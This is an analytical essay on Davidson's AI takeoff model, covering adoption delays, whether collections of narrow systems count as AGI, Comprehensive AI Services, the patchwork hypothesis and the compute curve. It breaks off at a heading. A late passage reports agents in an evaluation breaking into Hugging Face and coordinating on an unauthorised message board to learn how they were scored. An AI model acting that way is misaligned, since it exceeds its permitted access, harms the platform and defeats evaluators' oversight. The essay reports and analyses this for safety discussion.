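Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, takes the first view. In June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, he argued that the largest American companies were slow to use language models because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, not because management was stodgy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) more bluntly called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope". Borrowing a point from Steven Byrnes, he observed that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately. He argued that an AI with the abilities of a human worker should be easier to take on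 than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring it would also be less risky, since every copy of a tested model is equally good, whereas a new recruit may turn out badly.

Patel thought AI systems lacked the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point. A human assistant is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory. The assistant learns how a particular lab prepares its slides, then moves on to the next task.

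The exchange shows that a task can meet the one-year condition but fail the profit condition. Engineers could surely train a macrophage classifier within a year, but the biologist may spend just an hour a week classifying macrophages. At $50 an hour, that is about $2,500 a year, so a custom system that cost $50,000 to build would take 20 years to pay for itself even if it cost nothing to run. If most of a job consists of such tasks, AI could meet the one-year condition on nearly all of them and still fail the profit condition.

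There are two ways around the problem. The model could learn permanently from its work by updating its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, or it could be given everything it needs to know each time. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model with a long context (the amount of text it can take in at once), good summaries and detailed documentation could function as if it had learned on the job. Writing documentation is a change in workflow, so this would meet Davidson's definition even without permanent learning, provided a firm could make the change profitably within a year.

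Patel took this possibility seriously in a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become worth their pay, and he asked whether a model could fit those six months of experience into its context. He doubted it, partly because of the memory required. By his figures, the language model Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is about an hour of video. Newer designs compress this, and he did not think model design was the main obstacle. He imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and pass what it had learned to the underlying model.

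Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view of slow adoption. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and then organisations and sometimes laws have to change. The guide also warns against treating access as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Those models were already available in ChatGPT, so integration cannot explain the figure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that computers, an earlier example, took 15 years to show up clearly in economic data.

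On Patel's view, AI cannot readily perform the tasks that firms have not adopted it for, and low spending on AI is good evidence that it can readily perform only a low percentage of cognitive tasks. Davidson reasoned the same way in 2023, when he took estimates that the AI market was worth $10–100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. However, revenue can be much smaller than the value of the work, as with the insurer in the worked case, which pays $40,000 for work that used to cost $200,000. The inference also assumes that firms have already found most of the profitable uses, which is the point in dispute.

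The implications of Narayanan and Kapoor's view depend on the obstacle to using AI. If people just haven't changed their habits, AI may readily perform many tasks it is rarely used for, and the true percentage of tasks it can readily perform could be far higher than spending suggests. Other obstacles would defeat even a determined organisation. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost. No single airport or airline could replace it in a year by making it a priority. Tasks like that don't count as ones AI can readily perform, even if the AI becomes more capable.

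This second group poses a problem for Davidson's forecast. In the Full Takeoff Model, enough effective compute eventually brings the share of tasks AI can perform to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better capabilities alone will not automate the deciding and delivering layers of knowledge work. If they are right, and the obstacles take longer than a year to remove, no amount of compute would produce AGI in Davidson's sense.

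The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Patel's comparison with immigrants is persuasive for an AI that can do everything a good employee can, including learning the job. It is much weaker for an AI that can do 60% of a job, because a firm has to redesign the job around the AI, which it usually doesn't have to do for a new employee. Slow adoption today could therefore reflect both missing abilities and the difficulty of redesigning jobs. Both would lower the percentage of tasks that AI can readily perform, and adoption could still speed up sharply as AI becomes able to do whole jobs.

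### Delays in the forecast

Davidson distinguished the necessary delay, which is how long integration would take if organisations made it a priority, from the actual delay. "Readily" limits only the necessary delay. He thought better AI might shorten the actual delay, bringing it closer to the necessary delay. In the Full Takeoff Model, however, AI starts work as soon as it is capable and there is enough computing power to run it.

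Leaving out delays affects the forecast in two opposite ways. If AI reaches laboratories and chip factories later than in the model, it speeds up research later, and takeoff is slower. But if weak AI takes longer to fit into a workplace than strong AI, delays postpone 20%-AI more than AGI, and the time between the two shrinks. Davidson partly allowed for the second effect by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap.

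In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objected that a smaller gap cannot always substitute for delays. Both shorten takeoff, but they may produce very different growth during it. The reviewer gave the example of a software runaway, in which better AI improves AI software faster and faster. In theory, this growth can become infinitely fast only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks to zero.

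Suppose, for example, that the first doubling in software efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes six, the next three, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit within 24 months. But if it takes another month to put each improvement to use, the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

| Doublings | Time with no delay | Time with a one-month delay each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 months | 28 months |
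| 10 | 24 months | 34 months |
| 20 | 24 months | 44 months |

With the delay, software can double at most once a month. That is still very fast, but it is steady exponential growth rather than runaway growth. Shrinking the FLOP gap does not set the same limit, because it reduces how much progress AI has to make without stopping that progress from accelerating.

The reviewer thought it plausible that delays would fall towards zero as AI approached AGI, but wanted Davidson to either argue for that assumption or build the delays into the model. Davidson expected delays to be short in AI research and chip production. He also forecast a takeoff about 30% longer than the model's, partly to allow for delays. Forecasting a longer takeoff is reasonable if AI takes time to deploy, but it leaves open whether progress near the end would keep accelerating or settle at a steady rate.

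## Whether a collection of narrow systems counts as AGI

An insurer that hands its claims work to AI gets the same benefit whether it uses one program or twelve. Davidson's definition applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, since "an AI system, or collection of systems" can qualify as AGI. Very different arrangements fit this definition, and an argument against one may not apply to another.

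| Arrangement | Example | How the parts work together |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow specialists | A translation model, a chess program and a model that reads X-rays, each from its own training run | Engineers build each connection |
| Copies of one general model | Hundreds of copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and tools | The copies exchange ordinary text, and one copy can manage the others |
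| Mixed teams | One company's travel-booking agent pays another company's agent to check visa rules | Common protocols, plus some way to pay and to establish trust |

Copies of one general model are a borderline case. If a single copy could do every task, given the right tools and enough time, the model is already a unified system, and extra copies only add speed. The copies count as a collection only if their different tools and instructions let the group cover a range of tasks that no single copy could.

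### Why Davidson counts them together

In Davidson's framework, a task counts towards the percentage if at least one system can readily perform it. If one system covers 40% of tasks by weight and another covers 30%, together they cover between 40% and 70%, depending on how much they overlap. For a given share *x* of tasks covered, the formula 1/(1 − *x*) gives the same rise in output however many systems there are. Davidson therefore wrote that AGI could be one generally capable AI or many narrow ones working together, and that his model "sits better with the latter interpretation".

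Counting a collection of systems is also fair, because people perform all cognitive tasks only as a collection of specialists. No individual person meets the definition, since no surgeon can also do the work of a patent lawyer and an air traffic controller to a professional standard.

The Full Takeoff Model fits this reading less neatly than Davidson suggests. It measures progress by the largest training run, and one run produces one system. The model can represent a collection only indirectly, if the largest run indicates what developers could also achieve by training many smaller systems.

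Whether a collection of narrow systems counts as AGI affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Davidson based his estimate of the computing power needed for AGI on Ajeya Cotra's work on when developers could train one unified system. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges in a footnote that AGI might come earlier through many systems that each take less computing power to train. Suppose that a unified system needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, while 1,000 specialists that cover the same tasks need 10<sup>32</sup> each. The specialists need a tenth as much computing power in total, and their largest training run is 10,000 times smaller than the unified system's. A forecaster who tracked only the largest run would think AGI was still far off.

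Davidson expected developers to build a unified system that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks "very soon in calendar time" after AIs could collectively do every task. He did not explain why, but his other forecasts suggest a reason. A collection that can do every cognitive task can do AI research, and he expected the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less. In the example above, getting from 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> takes about 13 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take just over a year, even without additional chips.

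### Comprehensive AI Services

Davidson's preference for many AIs follows Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a mind with goals of its own. He proposed starting from the services AI systems provide to people, and called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

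Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of Drexler's report of the same name, describes a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate text.

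Any fixed list of services leaves gaps, but Drexler argues that a collection of services can be general because one of them is building new services, which lets the collection grow to fill any gap. This service includes interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing the system, monitoring its performance in use, and upgrading it. When no existing service covers a task, it either trains a new system or combines existing ones.

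Drexler expected automated AI research to lead to AGI. He reasoned that advances in AI will speed up all human tasks, including AI research. This improves the process that produces AI systems, without requiring any system to rewrite itself.

He also separated learning from competence. A person uses the same brain to learn a job and to do it, but AI developers can separate the two. They can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, perhaps millions of miles a day, train a better driving system centrally, and send it to every car. The system in each car doesn't need to learn on the road. A narrow system that never learns could therefore keep up with a changing job if another part of the collection does the learning.

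Drexler's critics mostly accepted that services could come first but doubted that they would stay separate. Shah thought recent AI research showed that a single system trained on a whole problem beats one that engineers assemble from parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language. He expected services to arrive earlier because they need less computing power, but he expected a single general system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

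In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to split among separate services. While writing it, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. Ngo accepted that an AGI might have parts, but he argued that parts with roles humans can specify and understand would be less competitive than parts that training had shaped freely. He added that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed those faculties, building them once, in a single system that could also learn new tasks quickly, would be more efficient.

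Wei Dai raised the same worry in a comment on Shah's summary, with the harder case of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train such a service on, and past technologies are a poor guide to new ones. The obvious solution is a general-purpose reasoner, but that could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he could not say how to build such a service. He saw CAIS as a projection from AI's progress so far, which had come one domain at a time.

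Developers have since mostly done what the critics expected. The same language model now translates, writes code and summarises contracts, and few people would train a separate model from scratch for each task. This weakens the case that AGI will consist of narrow specialists. It weakens Drexler's broader account less, because developers often use the general model in bounded roles, each with its own instructions and tools, and increasingly use it for AI research.

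### The case for requiring one system

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and amount of experience. He rejected the idea that a list of skills could show intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or hand-written rules. For example, if one program reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games and another reaches it after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A large collection of narrow systems would then mainly be evidence of its developers' intelligence.

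Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI series, use problems that the test-taker should not have seen before. In the third version, the test-taker explores unfamiliar game-like environments and has to work out the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve every environment and that the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). So a general model can now learn at least some new tasks quickly, which no set of frozen specialists could do. The 30-point difference came from the setup around the model, so even on a test meant for one system, the score depends on what counts as part of that system.

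The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question on the date of the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must be a "single unified software system" that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on two sets of test problems, one of general questions and one of programming. A set of specialised programs "cobbled together" for these tests does not count. As a sign of unity, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a question, or report its progress while it builds the car.

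A collection of narrow specialists would fail that condition because the program that moves the robot arm has no information about the conversation. A team of copies of one system might well pass, since the copy that speaks for the team could query the others about what they were doing, so the condition rules out fewer collections than it seems to.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed method for scoring a single system. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The method covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues tested AI on tasks adapted from those that psychologists give people. Under their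 definition, a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
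| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be like a person with amnesia. They acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and the weights are not based on pay.

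"A Definition of AGI" warns about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. For example, developers give a model without lasting memory a very long context to read each time, or connect a model that misremembers facts to a search engine. The result can look more general than it is. In Davidson's framework, by contrast, the search engine is part of the collection, and an AI that answers correctly with its help can perform the task.

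However, the two approaches give different answers only about workarounds that succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of computation and break down on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, AI that relies on long contexts cannot readily perform such work, and Davidson would not count it as AGI either. There is no reason to exclude successful workarounds from a forecast of output.

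The approaches also differ in what they compare AI with. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and leave out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% without knowing how to draft a patent. A collection that kept no memory of its work from one day to the next could do every job in the economy of 2020, but it would score no more than 90% and so not count as an AGI.

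### Do employers pay for learning and delegating?

Davidson's framework seems to answer all of this easily. People use their brains at work to learn new procedures, decide who does what and combine the results, so these are cognitive tasks. A collection that cannot do them fails the definition, so the definition doesn't need a separate rule that the collection be unified.

But the answer works only if delegating and coordinating carry significant weight when tasks are weighted by the pay people earned doing them in 2020. They easily do, because managers do a lot of both. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2023, management occupations had about 7% of employees and about 15% of pay. Managers also do other things, such as negotiating with suppliers, but many people who aren't managers coordinate too. A collection that could do everything except coordinate its own work would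 probably fall well short of "nearly all" tasks.

Learning is harder to price. Employers pay for some of it separately, for instance when new staff attend a training course. If employees stay for four years on average and spend half of their first six months learning, then learning takes three months out of 48, or about 6% of their pay. But most learning happens during other work. The biologist's assistant in Patel's example learns how the lab prepares its slides while looking at slides, and the pay for those hours is already counted under classifying cells. Counting it again under learning would make the weights add up to more than 100%.

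An AI's inability to learn therefore counts against it mainly because the definition requires it to perform tasks "readily", and only a little because learning is a cognitive task. Building a custom model for one small task can cost far more than the model saves, as with the biologist's slides. Combining narrow systems can also fail the "readily" requirement if reformatting one program's output for the next costs more than the two programs save.

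This protection helps but is incomplete, because tasks that appeared after 2020 do not count. A collection that could readily perform every task on the 2020 list would pass the test even if it were unable to do any new kind of work that appeared later. Drexler's service that builds new services would fix the problem, but it has almost no weight in the test. Davidson estimated that tens of thousands of people worked on software for the most advanced AI. If 50,000 of them earned $200,000 each, their pay would total $10 billion, or 0.02% of the $50 trillion that the world pays for labour. A collection could therefore perform 99.98% of tasks, weighted by pay, without the one ability that would make it general.

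Chollet's objection therefore still holds in a narrow form. The definition accounts for most failures to learn or coordinate in work that people already did in 2020, through weights or through the word "readily". It does not account for such failures in new work, unless "nearly all" is read to include the ability to extend the collection. That seems the sensible reading, since Davidson himself assumed that AGI would be able to handle new tasks.

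### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and three others at Google DeepMind, considers a collection that nobody designs, unlike the ones Drexler described, which developers design. Under its "patchwork" hypothesis, AGI first appears as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, with complementary skills.

For example, a network of agents could produce a financial report even if none of its members could do so alone. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to find trends, and the first summarizes the results. As a rough guide, if each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, the report is right only 77% of the time.

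Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. Most work does not need the best model, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. A firm that sorts a million emails a year would pay $50,000 for a model that costs five cents per email, but $5,000 for one that costs half a cent. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. This is a good reason to think specialised models will remain in use alongside general ones, but it does not show that a network of specialised models will reach AGI first.

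Agents in the network also need a way to find and understand each other. Connecting every pair of 30 agents separately would take 435 custom links, but with a common protocol each agent needs only one connection, for a total of 30. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general intelligence emerges late or not at all. If it becomes very easy, adoption could outpace safety measures.

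They describe two ways the change could happen. Skills might accumulate gradually, or somebody might introduce a better orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents, and the network might suddenly be able to do much more. In Davidson's terms, if the only thing missing was a way to join up the parts, a good orchestrator could raise the percentage of tasks AI can readily perform across many jobs at once, without anyone training a larger AI model. Davidson could count the orchestrator as a software improvement, but he assumed that software improves smoothly, so his model would not show the jump.

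The hypothesis also allows the patchwork to include people. They might supply legal standing, a trusted name or physical labor, perhaps without knowing what the whole network was doing. Such a network might be powerful, but it would not be an AGI on Davidson's definition if it depended on people for much of the thinking, because hiring a lawyer, for example, is not the same as performing the lawyer's task.

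Tomašev and colleagues' premise that individual models are patchy has weakened since their paper appeared. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, which tests AI models, put the figure for the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. A network has fewer gaps to fill as individual models become able to do more kinds of task.

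### What teams of agents have done

The most striking result so far from a team of AI agents is in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent worked throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

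Because the agents all came from OpenAI, this is strong evidence that copies of one general model can divide up a very hard problem and combine what they find, but it is almost no evidence about narrow specialists or mixed teams. Mathematics also suits teams unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, so one agent's mistake need not spoil another's work. No equivalent checker exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital, for example. The team's independence is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

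Google's agents built an operating system for under $1,000, which is similar evidence from programming. The same reservation applies, because it is easy to tell whether software runs. Neither result shows what a single agent could have done with the same resources.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of single agents and several kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and token budget for both. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. Teams tended to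 stop helping once a single agent could already succeed about 45% of the time.

These teams consisted of general language models in different roles, so this experiment also tested copies more than specialists. The results support Tomašev and colleagues on their own example, the financial report, and Ngo on work that needs one continuous train of thought. The 45% threshold suggests that teams help most when single models are weak. However, the models date from 2025, and the Navier–Stokes team shows that newer models can cooperate on a far larger scale.

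Another proposal, *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025), argues that better models will not supply the coordination AGI needs. It relies on a test of causal reasoning in which leading models score at least 96% for safety on questions about what someone has observed, but between 20% and 75% on questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The paper predicts that neither larger models nor more training in reasoning will bring the two scores within ten points of each other. It also predicts that adding a layer around the same model to check its work and keep a memory would close most of the gap.

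The prediction is useful because one good result from an unaided model would refute it. If it holds, a model plus its coordination layer would be the natural unit to test, and whether to call it one system or several would be mostly a matter of labels. There is no comparable evidence yet for mixed teams, which face problems of payment and trust that copies under one developer's control do not have.

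### Why the answer matters more for danger than for output

Whether one system or many do the work makes little difference to a forecast of output, provided the parts cooperate well enough for AI to perform the tasks readily. It could greatly affect how dangerous the AI is, however. Davidson noted that AI without plans of its own may be much less risky, and a collection of narrow services is the most obvious way to get such AI.

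Drexler gave several reasons to expect this. A service with a bounded task gains nothing from acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off. Services can compete with and criticise each other, so even a set of rational agents need not behave like one agent with one goal. According to Shah's summary, people can also monitor the system through the channels between services, even if nobody understands how each service works internally.

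Ngo agreed that superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single agent with unlimited goals, but he doubted whether it would stay that way. Something has to combine the services for each new task, and an overseer that does this well needs to understand the world broadly and be able to follow long plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Competition would also push people out. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the work of another, a company might drop the executive and give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

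Testing each part separately would not be enough to detect the problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between checking that each agent is safe and assuring the safety of the system the agents form by delegating to one another. Tomašev and colleagues write that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI when it emerged, and that it would be hard to tell who was responsible for what it did.

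Agents can work together without a developer setting them up as a team, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in most cases to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

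A translation model and a chess program could not have done this, because neither can read a message board or work out what another agent wants. Drexler's reassurance applies best to narrow specialists like these, and much less to copies of one general model, the kind of collection that has produced the most impressive results.

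## From the share of tasks AI can perform to a forecast date

In the Full Takeoff Model, the date of AGI depends mainly on how fast the largest training run grows, regardless of whether one system or many perform the tasks. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines economists' models of automation with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimate the computing power needed to train advanced AI partly by comparison with brains.

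### One round of the calculation

The model moves forward in short time steps, each with five stages:

1. Software, hardware and spending together set the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. A fixed curve converts that figure into the share of tasks AI can perform.
3. The available runtime compute determines how many of those tasks AI can take over from people.
4. Automation raises the output of goods and services and speeds up research on hardware and software.
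5. Higher output pays for more chips, research improves the chips and the software, and the next step begins from these higher values.

Better AI software speeds up further software progress in two ways. It makes the next training run more effective, so AI can do more kinds of research tasks, and it lets existing chips run more copies of AI on the tasks AI already does. Software improvements take effect sooner than better chip designs because they work on existing chips immediately, while new chips have to be manufactured first.

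The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simplified formula to estimate when AI's contribution becomes large. If AI does a share *f* of software research tasks,

research input = people<sup>1 − *f*</sup> × AI compute<sup>*f*</sup>

Suppose that AI compute grows by 100% a year and human effort on software research grows by 25%. AI then adds *f* × 100% to the growth of research input, so it adds 25% when *f* is a quarter. Davidson thought an *f* of about 35% was more realistic, because the tasks left to people would hold back the rest.

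Davidson also assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's value and invest more once it could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. From then on, the labour and capital going into hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour going into software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. Developers also rapidly increase the share of the world's chips that they use for the largest training run. At first, these changes raise effective compute about fivefold a year, even without help from AI. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer increase that share.

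Davidson used the 6% trigger instead of modeling why anyone would invest, and called his assumptions about investment "hacky".

### The curve from compute to tasks

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and training AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup>, an effective FLOP gap of 10<sup>4</sup>. The model's code calculates the rest of the curve from these two numbers. For each share of tasks, it divides the AGI requirement by a different power of *u*, the seventh root of the gap (about 3.7).

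| Share of tasks | AGI requirement divided by | Best guess (AGI at 10<sup>36</sup>, gap 10<sup>4</sup>) | Harder AGI (10<sup>39</sup>, gap 10<sup>7</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 50% | *u*<sup>4</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> |
| 20% | *u*<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 10% | *u*<sup>8.5</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
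| 5% | *u*<sup>9.5</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Just above 0% | *u*<sup>10.5</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

The code connects these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which puts the 6% trigger at about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. The curve gets steeper as compute increases. In the best-guess column, each 3.7-fold increase in compute adds 5 percentage points at the bottom of the curve, 10 points between 20% and 50%, and 12.5 points above that. Davidson thought some steepening was very likely, because recent tenfold increases in training compute had enabled AI to do very few additional tasks.

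The last column shows a flaw that critics found in the code, where raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can lower the requirement for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need long, compute-intensive training by trial and error, and raises the AGI requirement to 10<sup>39</sup>. This is no reason to change the estimate for easier work, so the forecaster keeps the 20% requirement at 10<sup>32</sup> by widening the gap to 10<sup>7</sup>. But *u* is now 10, the requirement for 5% falls to about a twelfth of its old value, and the surge in investment comes about two and a half years sooner.

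One critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% were fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. With this change, assuming that AGI is harder to achieve no longer affected the date of the surge, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6.

The critic also tried the opposite case, in which a new technique lets AI go from 20% of tasks to all of them with almost no extra compute. The gap is then close to 1, and so is *u*, so the original code puts every requirement at about 10<sup>32</sup>, including the one for 5% of tasks. Investors therefore recognize AI's potential three years later than in the best-guess run, even though AI has become easier to build. AGI still arrives just over a year sooner with the original code, compared with 3.4 years sooner with the rewritten code.

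A partial defence of the original formula is that if tasks above 20% need similar amounts of compute, tasks below 20% may too. But Davidson chose the shape partly for convenience. He thought the distance from 1% to 20% was at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, yet the code makes it half as large. In his example, AGI takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and the gap is 10<sup>4</sup>. Equal distances would put the 1% mark at 10<sup>22</sup>, less than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> developers had already used to train AI. AI should then have been able to do well over 1% of the world's cognitive work, but its revenues gave no sign of this. The shorter distance let users try large gaps without this contradiction. Changing the curve to fit Davidson's belief makes the best-guess date for AGI about two years earlier.

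A related criticism is of one of his main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if the AGI requirement stays the same. This holds in the model because a wider gap lets weaker AI start helping with research sooner. In reality, whatever slows takeoff might also make weak AI less helpful. If laboratories struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, both takeoff and the research leading to AGI could take longer. The critic found settings of this kind in which a wider gap came with later AGI.

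### Evidence for a gap of 10,000

The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so if AGI requires 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, the gap had to be less than about 10<sup>12</sup>. Davidson also judged that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, would not produce AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 10<sup>9</sup>. To estimate the gap within that limit, he used several kinds of indirect evidence and gave each a weight out of five.

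| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in training needs between kinds of task | about 10<sup>5</sup> | 4 |
| Improvement with training within one kind of task | about 10<sup>5</sup> | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across species | about 10<sup>3</sup> | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>3</sup> | 3 |
| Some tasks need training over much longer time spans | over 10<sup>5</sup> | 2 |
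| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The estimate in the first row comes largely from Lukas Finnveden's projections of how GPT language models would score on various benchmarks as they grew. In these projections, models would need about 10<sup>4</sup> times more training compute to pass 90% on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. Davidson reduced this factor to 10<sup>3</sup> because training methods had become more efficient, then multiplied it by 100 because paid work is more varied than benchmarks.

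The IQ estimate assumes that AI models gain as much from size as brains do, and that a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute. Studies suggest that a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 increases of 10%, or roughly 110 points, which spans IQs of 45 to 155. On these assumptions, the gap is a factor of 10<sup>2</sup> in training compute. But as Davidson pointed out, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI can be excellent at some tasks long before it is adequate at others, which makes the gap wider than comparisons between people suggest.

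The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also made this the main objection to the second row of the table. Davidson had calculated, for example, that 4 to 9 doublings of training compute would take a Go program from intermediate amateur to the best in the world. The reviewer replied that progress within one domain is weak evidence about the differences between domains. AI had already passed the whole human range in some domains without entering it in others. The reviewer wanted much more weight on the first row because the gap that matters is between the easiest and the hardest paid work.

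The reviewer also objected to averaging lower limits. If brain comparisons show that the gap is at least 10<sup>2</sup>, and benchmarks show that it is at least 10<sup>4</sup>, then the gap is at least 10<sup>4</sup>, not 10<sup>3</sup>. Some of the differences might also multiply. If language tasks span a factor of 10<sup>4</sup>, and tasks that AI must learn by trial and error need another 10<sup>4</sup>, the whole range could be 10<sup>8</sup>.

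These objections are convincing, and they suggest a gap wider than Davidson's 10<sup>4</sup>. Dropping the second row would make little difference because it gives the same estimate as the first, but treating the brain comparisons as lower limits removes most of the reason for an estimate below 10<sup>5</sup>. Each extra factor of ten would add about two and a half years to takeoff at the pace of human investment alone, or about one year with the average speed-up from AI Davidson found. The reviewer still thought there was a good chance of a faster takeoff than Davidson predicted, because a new algorithmic trick might make the calculation irrelevant.

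### From performing tasks to automating them

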